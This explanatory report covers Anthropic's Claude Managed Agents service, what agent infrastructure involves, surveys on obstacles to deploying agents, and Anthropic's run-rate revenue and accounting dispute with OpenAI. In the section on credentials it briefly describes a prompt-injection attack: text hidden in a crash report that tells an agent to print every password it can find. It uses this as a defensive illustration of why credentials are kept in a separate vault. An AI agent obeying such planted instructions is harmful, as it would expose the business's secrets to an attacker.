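# Claude Managed Agents and Anthropic's enterprise business, from the April 2026 launch to the filing to go public

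## What an AI agent needs in order to run, and how Anthropic sells Claude

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of language models and sells access to them. Anthropic (2026) reported on 6 April 2026 that its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion. Two days later it launched Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs AI agents for businesses on infrastructure that Anthropic operates.

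Journalists immediately connected the new service to Anthropic's revenue. WIRED's reporter, in an article that Ubirata Online reposted, treated the service as a way to profit from fast-growing sales to businesses, and the trade-press article *Anthropic takes the infrastructure headache out of AI agent development* makes the same connection. The connection is fair, because the revenue figure measures what customers already pay for Claude, and the service is an attempt to sell them the infrastructure around it as well.

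Anthropic based the launch on the view that businesses had trouble with agents because they lacked the infrastructure to run them. In *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), two of the company's engineers write that "infrastructure is what separates a prototype from a production agent". Anthropic rents out that infrastructure, so it has an interest in the claim being true. Whether it is true depends partly on what the infrastructure consists of, which one software bug can illustrate.

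### One bug, from report to repair

A language model takes in text and puts out text. Anthropic meters both in tokens, the small units the model divides text into. Anthropic estimates that a token is about 3.5 characters of English, which is a short word or part of a longer one. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A tool call is itself text, giving the tool's name and an input, and another program has to carry it out.

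Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer pastes in a discount code with a space at the end. A monitoring program files a crash report, and the shop wants an agent to fix the bug overnight.

The harness is the program that calls the model, passes on its tool requests and manages its input. It first sends the model the crash report, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to read the file where the crash occurred. The harness fetches the file and sends its text back to the model.

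That file is a copy in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run code and edit files without affecting the live shop. The model finds the line that compares the customer's code with the list of valid ones and writes a patch that removes all spaces first. It then requests the shop's automated tests, which the sandbox runs. One test fails because gift messages pass through the same function, and the patch has run their words together. The harness returns the failure to the model, which writes a narrower patch, and the tests pass on the second run. The practical difference from a conversation with a chatbot is that no person has read the failed test or typed a follow-up question.

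The agent now has to send the repair from the sandbox to GitHub, the hosting service for software projects where the shop keeps its code. Developers there propose a change by opening a "pull request" for colleagues to review. To open one, the agent needs credentials, such as a password or an access token, to prove that the shop has authorised the request. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens that measure text.) The shop would also like the agent to add a note to its bug tracker, which is another company's product. The harness can use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. If the tracker's maker offers an MCP server, a program that presents the tracker's functions in the standard form, nobody at the shop has to write a special connection.

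The run, from crash report to pull request, is one session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines a session by its append-only log of everything that happened. New entries go at the end and never overwrite old ones.

Although the shop is invented, the job is ordinary. Sentry, whose software monitors other companies' programs for errors, already had a debugging agent called Seer that traced a fault to its cause. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Managed Agents*, Sentry joined Seer to a Claude agent that writes the patch and opens the pull request.

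The loop is also why agents use so many tokens. The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to send the history again at every step. If the first request is 5,000 tokens long, each step adds 2,000, and the repair takes twenty steps, the last request is 43,000 tokens long, but the model processes 480,000 over the whole session. Caching lowers the cost, since Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently processed. *Claude Model Pricing*, published by Anthropic, lists the cached rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, at a tenth of the ordinary rate.

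### What the business has to supply besides the model

A developer could run this loop on a laptop in an afternoon, watching each step. Running it unattended every night is harder. The launch post lists five requirements for putting such an agent into service: isolated execution, saved progress, credential management, limited permissions and a trace of every step. Anthropic estimates that this work takes months.

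Isolation comes first because the model writes code that runs without anyone having checked it. A command that deletes the wrong folder could take the shop offline if it ran on a company server, but in a sandbox it deletes only a copy. One sandbox is not hard to set up, but it is difficult to create a fresh one for each of several hundred sessions, close them all afterwards and decide which parts of the internet each may reach.

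An agent also needs saved state, which includes the history of the session and the half-edited files. Agents can work for hours, and machines fail. If the computer running the harness stops fifty minutes into the job and the log existed only in its memory, the shop has paid for fifty minutes of tokens and has nothing. Anthropic says its own first design had a version of this problem. It kept the harness, sandbox and log together in one container, a sealed-off package of software, so when the container failed, the session was lost.

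Credentials raise a security problem specific to language models. A model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a malicious customer might type a line into the discount box that ends up in a crash report and tells the agent to print every password it can find. If the passwords are in the same environment as the code the model writes, the attacker only needs the model to comply once. Anthropic's engineers concluded that the sandbox should have no access to the credentials, and their service keeps them in a separate store called the vault.

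An agent needs permissions as well as credentials. A credential gets the agent into GitHub, and permissions determine what it may do there. For example, it might be allowed to open a pull request but not to merge one into the live code. When a developer is at the keyboard, permissions need little planning because the harness can stop and ask. When the agent runs overnight, no one is there to answer, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions it may take alone in each system it uses.

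Last, the business needs a record of what the agent did. Anthropic's test is whether, after an agent has worked alone for an hour and done "something surprising", its owner can reconstruct every step. A programmer wants the record to find out why the gift messages lost their spaces, while an auditor wants it for other reasons and may want it years later.

None of the five items makes the model better at finding the bug. This supports Anthropic's diagnosis, since a model can be good enough for a job that a company still cannot safely give it. But the shop in the example also relied on things that no infrastructure supplier provides. Someone had written a test for gift messages, without which the faulty first patch would have gone through, and someone has to review the pull request in the morning. Anthropic's description of the service also leaves the customer to define the agent's tasks, tools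 and guardrails. We cannot tell from the list alone how much of the delay in putting agents to work came from the five items and how much came from the work left to the customer.

### By the token, through a cloud company, or by subscription

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its product line from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The Claude Platform is for customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. Claude Code, a coding agent, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, are finished applications.

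Customers on the Claude Platform buy directly from Anthropic and pay by the token, with separate rates for the text the model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed a million input tokens at $8 for Claude Fable 5.2, $4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with output tokens at five times those rates. At the Opus rates, the twenty-step repair costs $1.92 for input before any caching, plus 20 cents for output if the model writes 500 tokens at each step. Customers can send requests to the bare model and supply the harness and everything else themselves, or they can use Claude Managed Agents, for which Anthropic adds $0.08 for each hour a session is actively running.

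Many large companies would rather not add another supplier. They already have contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often with a commitment to spend a set amount, and all three sell Claude. They also charge by the token, though Google Cloud offers reserved capacity for a fixed fee as well. Who operates the service depends on the route.

Customers can get Claude through Amazon in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Claude and is the only company that processes the customer's data. With the other option, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the service and AWS handles only sign-in and billing. This option usually gets new features on the day of their release, but the data may leave Amazon's systems, and Anthropic directs customers in some regulated industries to Bedrock. By November 2026 Google Cloud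 offered a similar choice under the names "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* explains that customers can pay for either through their existing Google account.

Microsoft's arrangement is a little different. Claude is available in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, and runs either on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or on Anthropic's hardware. Anthropic operates the service in both cases, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic is also the seller, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports from Microsoft's documentation, although the charge appears on the customer's Azure bill and can count towards an Azure spending commitment.

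| Route for buying by the token | Who operates the service | Who sends the bill | Claude Managed Agents, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | No |
| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google | Yes |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google | No |
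| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft | No |

The last column is based on Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which still labeled the service "beta" seven months after its launch. Anthropic offers the service only through some of the routes it operates itself. A company that buys Claude through Bedrock because its own rules require Amazon to hold the data cannot get the agent service that way.

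The cloud companies that resell Claude also supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processors, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider. The $30 billion figure came from an announcement that was mainly about an agreement with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for more TPUs from 2027. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft has also invested.

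The remaining way to pay is by subscription. In November 2026 Anthropic listed a free plan, three paid plans for individuals (Pro, Max and Ultra) and two for organisations (Team and Enterprise). Individual subscribers pay a flat fee to use Claude up to a limit, which is five times as high on Max as on Pro. According to the software vendor Morph, the Enterprise plan costs $20 a month for each user, plus usage at the same token rates that developers pay.

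Every paid plan includes Claude Code, so a developer at the online shop could use it to repair the checkout page on an ordinary subscription. She would need hardly any of the five items, because the files are on her own laptop, she has already signed in to GitHub, and she can refuse any step that looks wrong. If the shop wants the same work done on hundreds of reports at three in the morning, someone has to build or rent the remaining items.

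## Before April 2026: how businesses built agents and what held them back

Before April 2026, businesses building an agent on Claude started with one of two Anthropic products, the Messages API or the Claude Agent SDK. Neither came with a place to run the agent, but the SDK left much less to build than the API did.

### Writing the loop by hand

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program can make to another. Through the Messages API, a developer's program sends text to Claude and gets text back. Anthropic has added many features since it opened Claude to developers in 2023, but each request still gets one reply, and the developer's program decides what to do next. That is enough for summarising a document or sorting support tickets.

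An agent also needs the loop, and with the Messages API the developer has to write the program that runs it. A basic version is short, but long jobs make it harder to write because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a session that opens enough files will fill it. The program then has to shorten or drop some of the text without losing what the model needs next, such as a test result.

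The loop also needs upkeep, since a fix for one model's weakness can be wrong for the next model. Anthropic's engineers say Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared the end of its context window, even when it had room left, so they made their harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, but the harness still reset the context. The resets slowed the agent down and sometimes discarded cached text by mistake, according to AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the same engineers. A customer with the same fix in its own harness would have had to discover for itself that the fix was now causing problems.

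*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) gives an idea of how much work such upkeep can take. It reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. That work presumably includes rewriting prompts and retesting as well as changing the harness, so harness upkeep alone must take less.

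Once she had written the loop, the developer still had to provide machines to run it on and all five items on Anthropic's list.

### Borrowing the harness from Claude Code

The Claude Agent SDK (software development kit) is a package of code that developers build into their own programs. It contains Claude Code's harness, which includes the loop, the tools for editing files and running commands, and the code that manages the context window. Anthropic keeps tuning the harness for new models, so customers no longer have to.

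Developers who use the SDK have to host their agents themselves. The SDK starts a copy of Claude Code as a separate program, which keeps its working folder and session files on the local disk. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* therefore describes every running agent as "a long-lived process tied to local state". An ordinary web service can keep its data elsewhere, so a company can add and remove machines as traffic changes. But it can't safely remove a machine while an agent is halfway through a task there, unless the developer has arranged to copy the files and session history to another location.

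The October 2025 version of the hosting guide recommends one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk for each instance. If the online shop gave each of 300 overnight repairs its own container, it would need 300 processors, 300 GiB of memory and 1,500 GiB of disk at three in the morning, and almost nothing at noon. The guide notes that several companies specialise in secure containers for this purpose. The shop could rent the containers, but it had to write the software to start, load and shut them down.

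Security was also mostly the developer's job. In its security guidance for the SDK, Anthropic suggests isolating the container, restricting its network access and sending requests through a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service that can supply the credential so that the agent never sees it. Which of these measures to use, and how strictly, depends on the customer's risks.

| Work | With the Messages API | With the Claude Agent SDK |
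|---|---|---|
| Loop, tools and context management | Developer writes them | Anthropic supplies them |
| Tuning the harness for new models | Developer | Anthropic |
| Machines and scaling | Developer | Developer |
| Session history | Developer designs and stores it | SDK writes it; developer keeps it safe |
| Isolation | Developer | SDK has sandboxing tools; developer sets the outer boundary |
| Credentials and permissions | Developer | Developer |
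| Trace of each step | Developer | SDK exports it; developer supplies the monitoring system |

The amount of work in the right-hand column depends on the agent. In an Anthropic tutorial, the same agent code runs on Modal, a service that starts and stops machines automatically, or on a company's own cluster. The computing on Modal costs a few cents, and according to the tutorial, an agent in a container can change hosts without being rewritten. This is hard to reconcile with months of work, but a tutorial agent has no confidential data and no customers who are affected when it fails.

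### Whose tools businesses were using

Few of the businesses that the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed in early 2026 relied mainly on Anthropic's tools for running agents. It asked 56 organisations in January and 70 in February, all with more than 100 employees, about their main "orchestration" platform. Orchestration means coordinating agents by deciding what runs when, what each agent may access and what happens if a step fails. Microsoft led with 35.7% in January and 38.6% in February. OpenAI rose from 23.2% to 25.7%, and Anthropic from zero to 5.7%.

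The 5.7% represents four respondents, as VentureBeat itself pointed out in May. That is too few to establish the growth that VentureBeat expected the new service to build on. If four of the 126 respondents used Anthropic's tools and chance alone decided who answered in which month, all four would fall in February about one time in eleven. Even if the 70 February respondents were a random sample of the market, Anthropic's true share could have been anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

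Microsoft's lead over OpenAI is also uncertain, since it is only 27 respondents to 18. The February survey does support the rougher conclusion that Microsoft was well ahead of Anthropic, if the respondents resemble the market. They may not, because they chose to take part.

Later rounds of the survey give more reason for caution. Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Large companies do not change their main platform every month, and Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, notes that the leader changed as the sample changed. Of the 162 enterprises that named a main platform in August, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Of the 45 that had Anthropic's tools somewhere in their systems, 17 made them their main platform, compared with 52 of the 75 that had OpenAI's.

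### Was infrastructure the obstacle?

Anthropic's engineers blame missing infrastructure and say that their service cuts the time from prototype to production from months to days. In support, some customers have since reported saving time. Outside studies cover the obstacles in more detail than the time required. In most of the surveys, people who build agents complained most about something other than hosting, isolation, session storage or credentials, which suggests that infrastructure was not the main obstacle.

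The largest survey comes from LangChain, which makes software for building, monitoring and testing agents. *State of Agent Engineering* draws on 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. Quality, which covers accuracy, consistency and following company policy, was the most common barrier to production, at 32%. Slow responses came next, at 20%, but in companies with more than 2,000 employees, security was second, at 24.9%. Most respondents already had tracing, one of the five items on Anthropic's list, since 89% had some way to observe their agents. Only 52% tested their agents on a prepared set of tasks.

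LangChain sells testing tools, so it benefits from a finding that quality is the problem, just as Anthropic benefits from the view that infrastructure is. The survey's respondents also lean towards technology companies (63%) and firms with fewer than 100 people (49%). One result favours Anthropic's view. Agents were in production at 67% of organisations with more than 10,000 employees, against 50% of those with fewer than 100. LangChain suggests that big companies have invested more in platform teams and infrastructure. That may be so, but they also run more projects, and a company needs only one working agent to be counted as having agents in production.

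*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. It concentrates on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, and concludes that reliability is the main challenge. The ranking behind that conclusion rests on only 29 answers, of which 11 put "core technical performance" first. This category includes reliability, but also speed, computing resources and the ability to handle more users, much of which Anthropic would call infrastructure. The ranking therefore doesn't distinguish people whose agents give wrong answers from people whose servers cannot keep up.

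In the interviews, at least seven teams did not have enough test cases to judge their agents and relied on experts while they built more. At least five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, and at least five had trouble fitting the agent into older systems with their own security and compliance rules. The harness does not seem to have been much of an obstacle. Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their own on direct calls to a model's API, and some described the basic loop as straightforward.

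These teams had all got an agent to real users, though, so they don't include any team that gave up because it had nowhere safe to run its agent. Fifteen of the 20 also came from late-stage or mature organisations, which are more likely to have servers and security staff already.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) partly fills that gap because it draws on interviews with 16 people from 12 companies at different stages of adoption. Seven companies used only AI assistants in their regular software work. Four had given agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 had experimented with more advanced uses than those in their regular work.

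The interviewees described four recurring barriers. Agents could not find information scattered across the company, and models did poorly on in-house code and programming languages. Some confidential data could not leave the premises. Nobody could show in advance how an unpredictable system would behave, which ruled out safety-related work at one regulated company. Hosting could partly solve the confidentiality problem but would hardly help with the other three. The company that ran several agents together gives some support to Anthropic's position, since it had a single cloud platform and little old software to work around. Even there, people had to check whether the output made sense.

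The complaints are similar among people who build coding agents. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, followed by a survey of another 80. The six challenges it reports include tests that do not reliably show whether an agent works, code that arrives faster than developers can understand it, and agents that behave differently after the provider updates the model. Hosting is not one of the six. But 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at big technology companies, and the researchers picked the six from a longer list partly because they added something new, so they might have left out an ordinary complaint about servers.

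Hosting was not the leading obstacle in Anthropic's own research either. For *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025. The leading obstacles were integration with existing systems (46%), implementation costs (43%), access to good data (42%) and managing change among staff (39%). The implementation costs may include spending on building infrastructure. Still, the report advises companies to treat the introduction of AI as "a systems challenge, not just a software purchase", even though Anthropic was about to sell software that provided this infrastructure.

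The clearest outside support for Anthropic's diagnosis is in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review. It concludes that many limitations come less from the models than from "gaps in engineering infrastructure and architectural standardization". But "infrastructure" has a broader meaning here than in Anthropic's list. The review bases its conclusion partly on problems with reliability and evaluation, and a sandbox does not check whether the agent's answer is right. The review therefore supports the claim that businesses need better engineering around the model, but it does not show that hosting, session storage and a vault would be enough.

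*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) reports that teams had infrastructure problems. They struggled to scale their systems and needed "glue" software to connect their monitoring and workflow tools. It also describes agents that failed because they did not fit what the business needed. Better hosting would have let those agents run at a larger scale without making them more useful to the business.

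The research firm Forrester blames the companies. Its *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production. LangChain's figure for production was 57%, probably higher because Forrester excludes what it calls "agentish" chatbots. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey of 107 enterprises in which 35% said that at most a quarter of their systems were true multi-step agents. A company with one such agent and twenty chatbots could truthfully tell LangChain that it had agents in production.

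Anthropic's claim is therefore too strong. Businesses need the infrastructure, and some lacked it. But many of the teams in these studies had enough to release an agent to users and still could not trust what it did without checking.

### What a hosted agent platform can take over

A hosted agent platform can supply machines, sandboxes, session storage, a vault and a trace. It can also take over harness upkeep, at least when the customer moves from one Claude model to the next. Companies without a platform team should gain the most from this, but the interview studies contain little about them, so the surveys may understate how much hosting matters to a firm like the online shop.

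Platforms can also provide spending limits. In Plumb's survey, 30% of enterprises controlled their agents' spending with caps built into a platform, while 21% only looked at the logs afterwards.

A platform can limit the damage from unreliable agents. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed coped with unreliability by restricting what their agents could do. Six let the agent read data but not change it, and three ran it in a sandbox or simulated environment. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A hosted platform provides the sandbox and permission settings, so customers don't have to build them. These keep some of the agent's mistakes from reaching the live system, though they don't reduce how many it makes.

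Security is less simple, because a company that wants help with it may not want that help from a model provider. Security and permissions were the most common reason for choosing a platform in VentureBeat's February survey (37.1%) and the most common worry about platforms in Plumb's (37%). Handing credentials to a specialist may well be safer than leaving them beside the agent's code, but the customer then has to trust the specialist. A customer whose data must stay on its premises cannot use a service that runs entirely on Anthropic's machines.

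Customers still handle most of the integration and data access themselves. MCP can connect an agent to an old inventory system, but somebody has to tell the agent that the system lists discontinued products as "pending". If nobody has written that down, the agent is unlikely to work it out.

Customers are also still responsible for evaluation, and hosted platforms do not seem to have settled whether businesses can trust agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports survey results from organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said they allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. A fall that large in one month may be due largely to differences in who answered.

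Until companies trust automated checks, people have to review the agents' work, and hosting can give them more to review. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that human review was already a bottleneck and that keeping up gets harder as agents produce more. If the shop rents enough sandboxes to run 300 repairs overnight, its developers could have 300 pull requests to review the next morning.

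## January to April 2026: how Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $30 billion

Businesses bought much more of the model itself despite their trouble with agents. Anthropic announced on 6 April 2026 that its run-rate revenue had surpassed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. None of this growth came from Claude Managed Agents, which was not yet on sale.

The $30 billion was a run rate, not a year's revenue. eNCA's *Anthropic partners with Broadcom and Google for AI chips* put Anthropic on pace to bring in about that much during 2026, a forecast Anthropic itself had not made. VentureBeat warned its readers about the difference, but also wrote that Anthropic had reached in under three years what took the software company Salesforce about twenty. Salesforce's $30 billion was revenue earned over a year, and Anthropic had earned far less. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn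 of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts its revenue for all of 2025 at $4.585 billion, about half its run rate at the end of that year.

### Four weeks of sales, multiplied by thirteen

Anthropic did not give its formula for run-rate revenue in the announcement. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews later published a description from "a person familiar with the matter", which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes. For customers who pay by use, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales by 13. For subscribers, it multiplies one month's payments by 12, then adds the two results. The news site The Information had reported the same calculation earlier, according to The Decoder.

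Suppose metered customers spent $1.85 billion in the past 28 days and subscribers paid $500 million in the past month. Multiplying the first amount by 13 gives $24.05 billion and the second by 12 gives $6 billion, for a run rate of just over $30 billion. This split is invented, though probably close to the real one. Thirteen periods of 28 days come to 364 days, so multiplying by 13 does not inflate the result. But 28 days is a short time, and any temporary rise or fall in metered spending during it is also multiplied by 13.

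Willison (2026) relays an anecdote from the news outlet Axios that suggests how much this can matter. A consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. The story is anonymous and second-hand. But if it is true, and the whole bill fell within one 28-day window, the spending added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate. That amount would have dropped out a few weeks later, once the client had presumably set some limits.

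| Date | Run-rate revenue | The same rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | $7 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | $83 million |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Early March 2026 | about $19 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | $2.5 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | $3.9 billion |
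| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | $5.4 billion |

Anthropic announced the figures for the end of 2025, February, April and May. It released the May figure late that month, together with a funding round. The March figure and the two from 2024 appear in VentureBeat's article and in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), an analysis by the research firm Futurum. The July figure has the weakest support. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn*, Reuters attributed it to a person familiar with the company's finances.

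The number of large customers grew about as fast as the run rate. In February, over 500 businesses were each spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic, and by 6 April, 53 days later, more than 1,000 were. These amounts are also annualised. If Anthropic multiplies by 13 here as well, a business needed to spend only about $77,000 in four weeks to count. Some or all of the added businesses may have been existing customers that increased their spending. If every customer had doubled its spending, all those that had been spending between $500,000 and $1 million would have passed $1 million. The count does suggest that the growth was not confined to a handful of accounts.

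Journalists often call the run rate "annual recurring revenue", or ARR, as in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (Nusca, 2026). The term comes from software sold by subscription. If a company signs a contract to pay $120,000 a year for accounting software, the seller can call that revenue recurring because the customer has promised to pay it. Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such promise for the revenue they bring in. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who paid for what they used. Many contracts let the customer use less, or leave, with little or no notice.

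Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering lower token prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, Kahn reports. That is less than it had sold in the previous three months.

Revenue can recur without a contract. A household can cut its electricity use at any time, yet the supplier can still predict next month's bill fairly well. Spending on Claude may prove similarly predictable at companies that have built it into their daily work, but nobody could know this in April 2026, when most of the spending was only a few months old. Anthropic's own term, "run-rate revenue", is better than "annual recurring revenue" (ARR) because it doesn't imply that customers will keep spending. Some reports, including The Indian Panorama's *AI market is ours*, use ARR to mean "annual run-rate"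 instead.

### Checking the figure against filed revenue

In the spring, outsiders could not verify the run rate, and some doubted it. Willison mentions that the writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure. Willison himself thought Anthropic had little reason to lie, because giving false figures to people who were investing billions would be securities fraud, and the real numbers would come out anyway when it filed to go public. This is a good argument that Anthropic did not make the figure up, but four good weeks may still not have given a fair picture of its revenue.

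The run-rate can be checked against the prospectus, which, according to Rijo, reports revenue of $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second.

A run rate of $30 billion means $2.5 billion a month, or $7.5 billion over three months. In the second quarter, customers spent $11.555 billion, 54% more than the April rate implied. That is $3.85 billion a month, or about $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced for May, the middle month of the quarter. Anthropic had told investors to expect $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to Patience.

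This shows that the April figure was not a passing peak, but it could still have been exaggerated when Anthropic published it, since fast growth in May and June could have made up the difference. The first quarter is a better test, because most of the four weeks behind the April figure fell in March.

The early March run rate of $19 billion mostly reflects February's sales, which puts February at about $1.6 billion. January must have been lower, since the run rate was about $9 billion at the start of the year and only $14 billion by 12 February. A reasonable guess for January is $1 billion. Subtracting both months from the first-quarter total of $4.731 billion leaves about $2.1 billion for March, or a yearly rate of about $26 billion. Sales were climbing steeply, so the four weeks up to 6 April would have been above the March average, and a rate of just over $30 billion is about what one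 would expect.

The estimate is too rough to distinguish a run rate of $30 billion from one of $28 billion, because every $100 million added to the guess for January takes $1.2 billion off the yearly rate for March. It would have exposed a large exaggeration, though, and there is no sign of one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on its accuracy. Still, a company has much more to lose by misstating revenue in a prospectus than in a blog post, and the revenue figures in Anthropic's prospectus and blog post agree.

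### Who counts the cloud company's share?

Agreement between the two sets of figures cannot show how much of a sale made through a cloud company should count as Anthropic's revenue.

Suppose a customer buys $100 worth of Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented figure, since the real shares vary by partner). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses under gross reporting, or $80 of revenue and no expense under net reporting. It has $80 left either way, so the choice changes its reported revenue but not its profit.

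Anthropic reports gross revenue and, according to The Decoder, books the cloud companies' shares as sales and marketing costs. US accounting rules allow gross or net reporting, depending on which company is the "principal" in the sale, roughly the one that controls the product and is responsible to the customer for delivering it. The other company is a go-between that earns a commission. Anthropic considers itself the principal. OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal when OpenAI's models are sold through Microsoft's Azure, so on a $100 sale there, OpenAI records only its own share, about $20.

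Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, as saying that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about this. The answer might even differ between the ways Anthropic sells Claude, depending on the contracts. Anthropic's case for being the principal looks strong where it operates the service itself, but a sceptic could reasonably call Amazon the principal on Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon operates.

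In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, criticized the practice in an internal memo that leaked to the press. She wrote that Anthropic was "grossing up" the shares that go to Amazon and Google, and that this "overstates their run rate by roughly $8 billion". Subtracting that amount would lower Anthropic's run rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, which, as Gizmodo pointed out, was less than OpenAI's, at about $24 billion. Other reports put OpenAI's at $25 billion. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observes that such figures are easy to attack because private companies reveal so little about how they calculate them.

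Anthropic defends the method on the grounds that it is the principal and the cloud companies are sales channels. A source familiar with the company's finances later told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower its revenue by only about 6% to 10%. That would cut April's $30 billion by about $1.8 billion to $3 billion, leaving Anthropic at about $27 billion to $28.2 billion, still ahead of OpenAI.

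The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about which company was ahead in April. Both come from people who may have an interest in the result, and Axios's source is anonymous. But the $8 billion estimate is harder to reach, because it would require the cloud companies to keep an unusually large share of sales. It is 27% of the run rate, so they would have had to keep 27 cents of each dollar if every Anthropic sale had gone through them, and 53 cents if half had. The smaller estimate is an effect of 6% to 10%. If the cloud companies keep 20%, that means between 30% and 50% of Anthropic's sales go through them.

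OpenAI may have arrived at an $8 billion deduction by assuming that Anthropic's terms resemble OpenAI's own on Azure, where the maker of the model gets only about a fifth of the sales. On those terms, $10 billion of sales through cloud companies would be enough to produce the deduction. This is only a guess at OpenAI's reasoning.

OpenAI's figure is also partly gross. Dresser wrote that OpenAI reports its revenue share with Microsoft on a net basis, according to The Decoder. Yet The Information had found that OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports its revenue before subtracting that payment. Both can be true if Dresser meant only sales through Azure. A fair comparison of what each company keeps after paying its partners would reduce OpenAI's $25 billion by as much as $5 billion, as well as converting Anthropic's figure.

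Anthropic was therefore probably ahead in April, by a few billion dollars. By the summer it was ahead regardless of the accounting. Axios put Anthropic at over $65 billion and OpenAI at over $40 billion, and cutting Anthropic's figure by the full 27% would still leave about $48 billion.

Dresser also suggested that OpenAI's method was closer to what a public company would have to follow. The prospectus seems to be evidence against this. If Anthropic had removed a quarter of its revenue before filing, its first-quarter figure would have been well below what the run rates imply, and it was not. The dispute also has little effect on the growth rate, because net revenue triples when gross revenue does, as long as the cloud companies' share of Anthropic's sales stays about the same.

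### What customers were buying

In February 2026 Claude Code had a run rate of over $2.5 billion, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total. It had already reached $1 billion within six months of its public launch in mid-2025, so it can have supplied only about $1.5 billion of the $5 billion that Anthropic added between the end of 2025 and 12 February. These figures do not fully support VentureBeat's description of the growth as "to a remarkable degree, a single-product story" about Claude Code.

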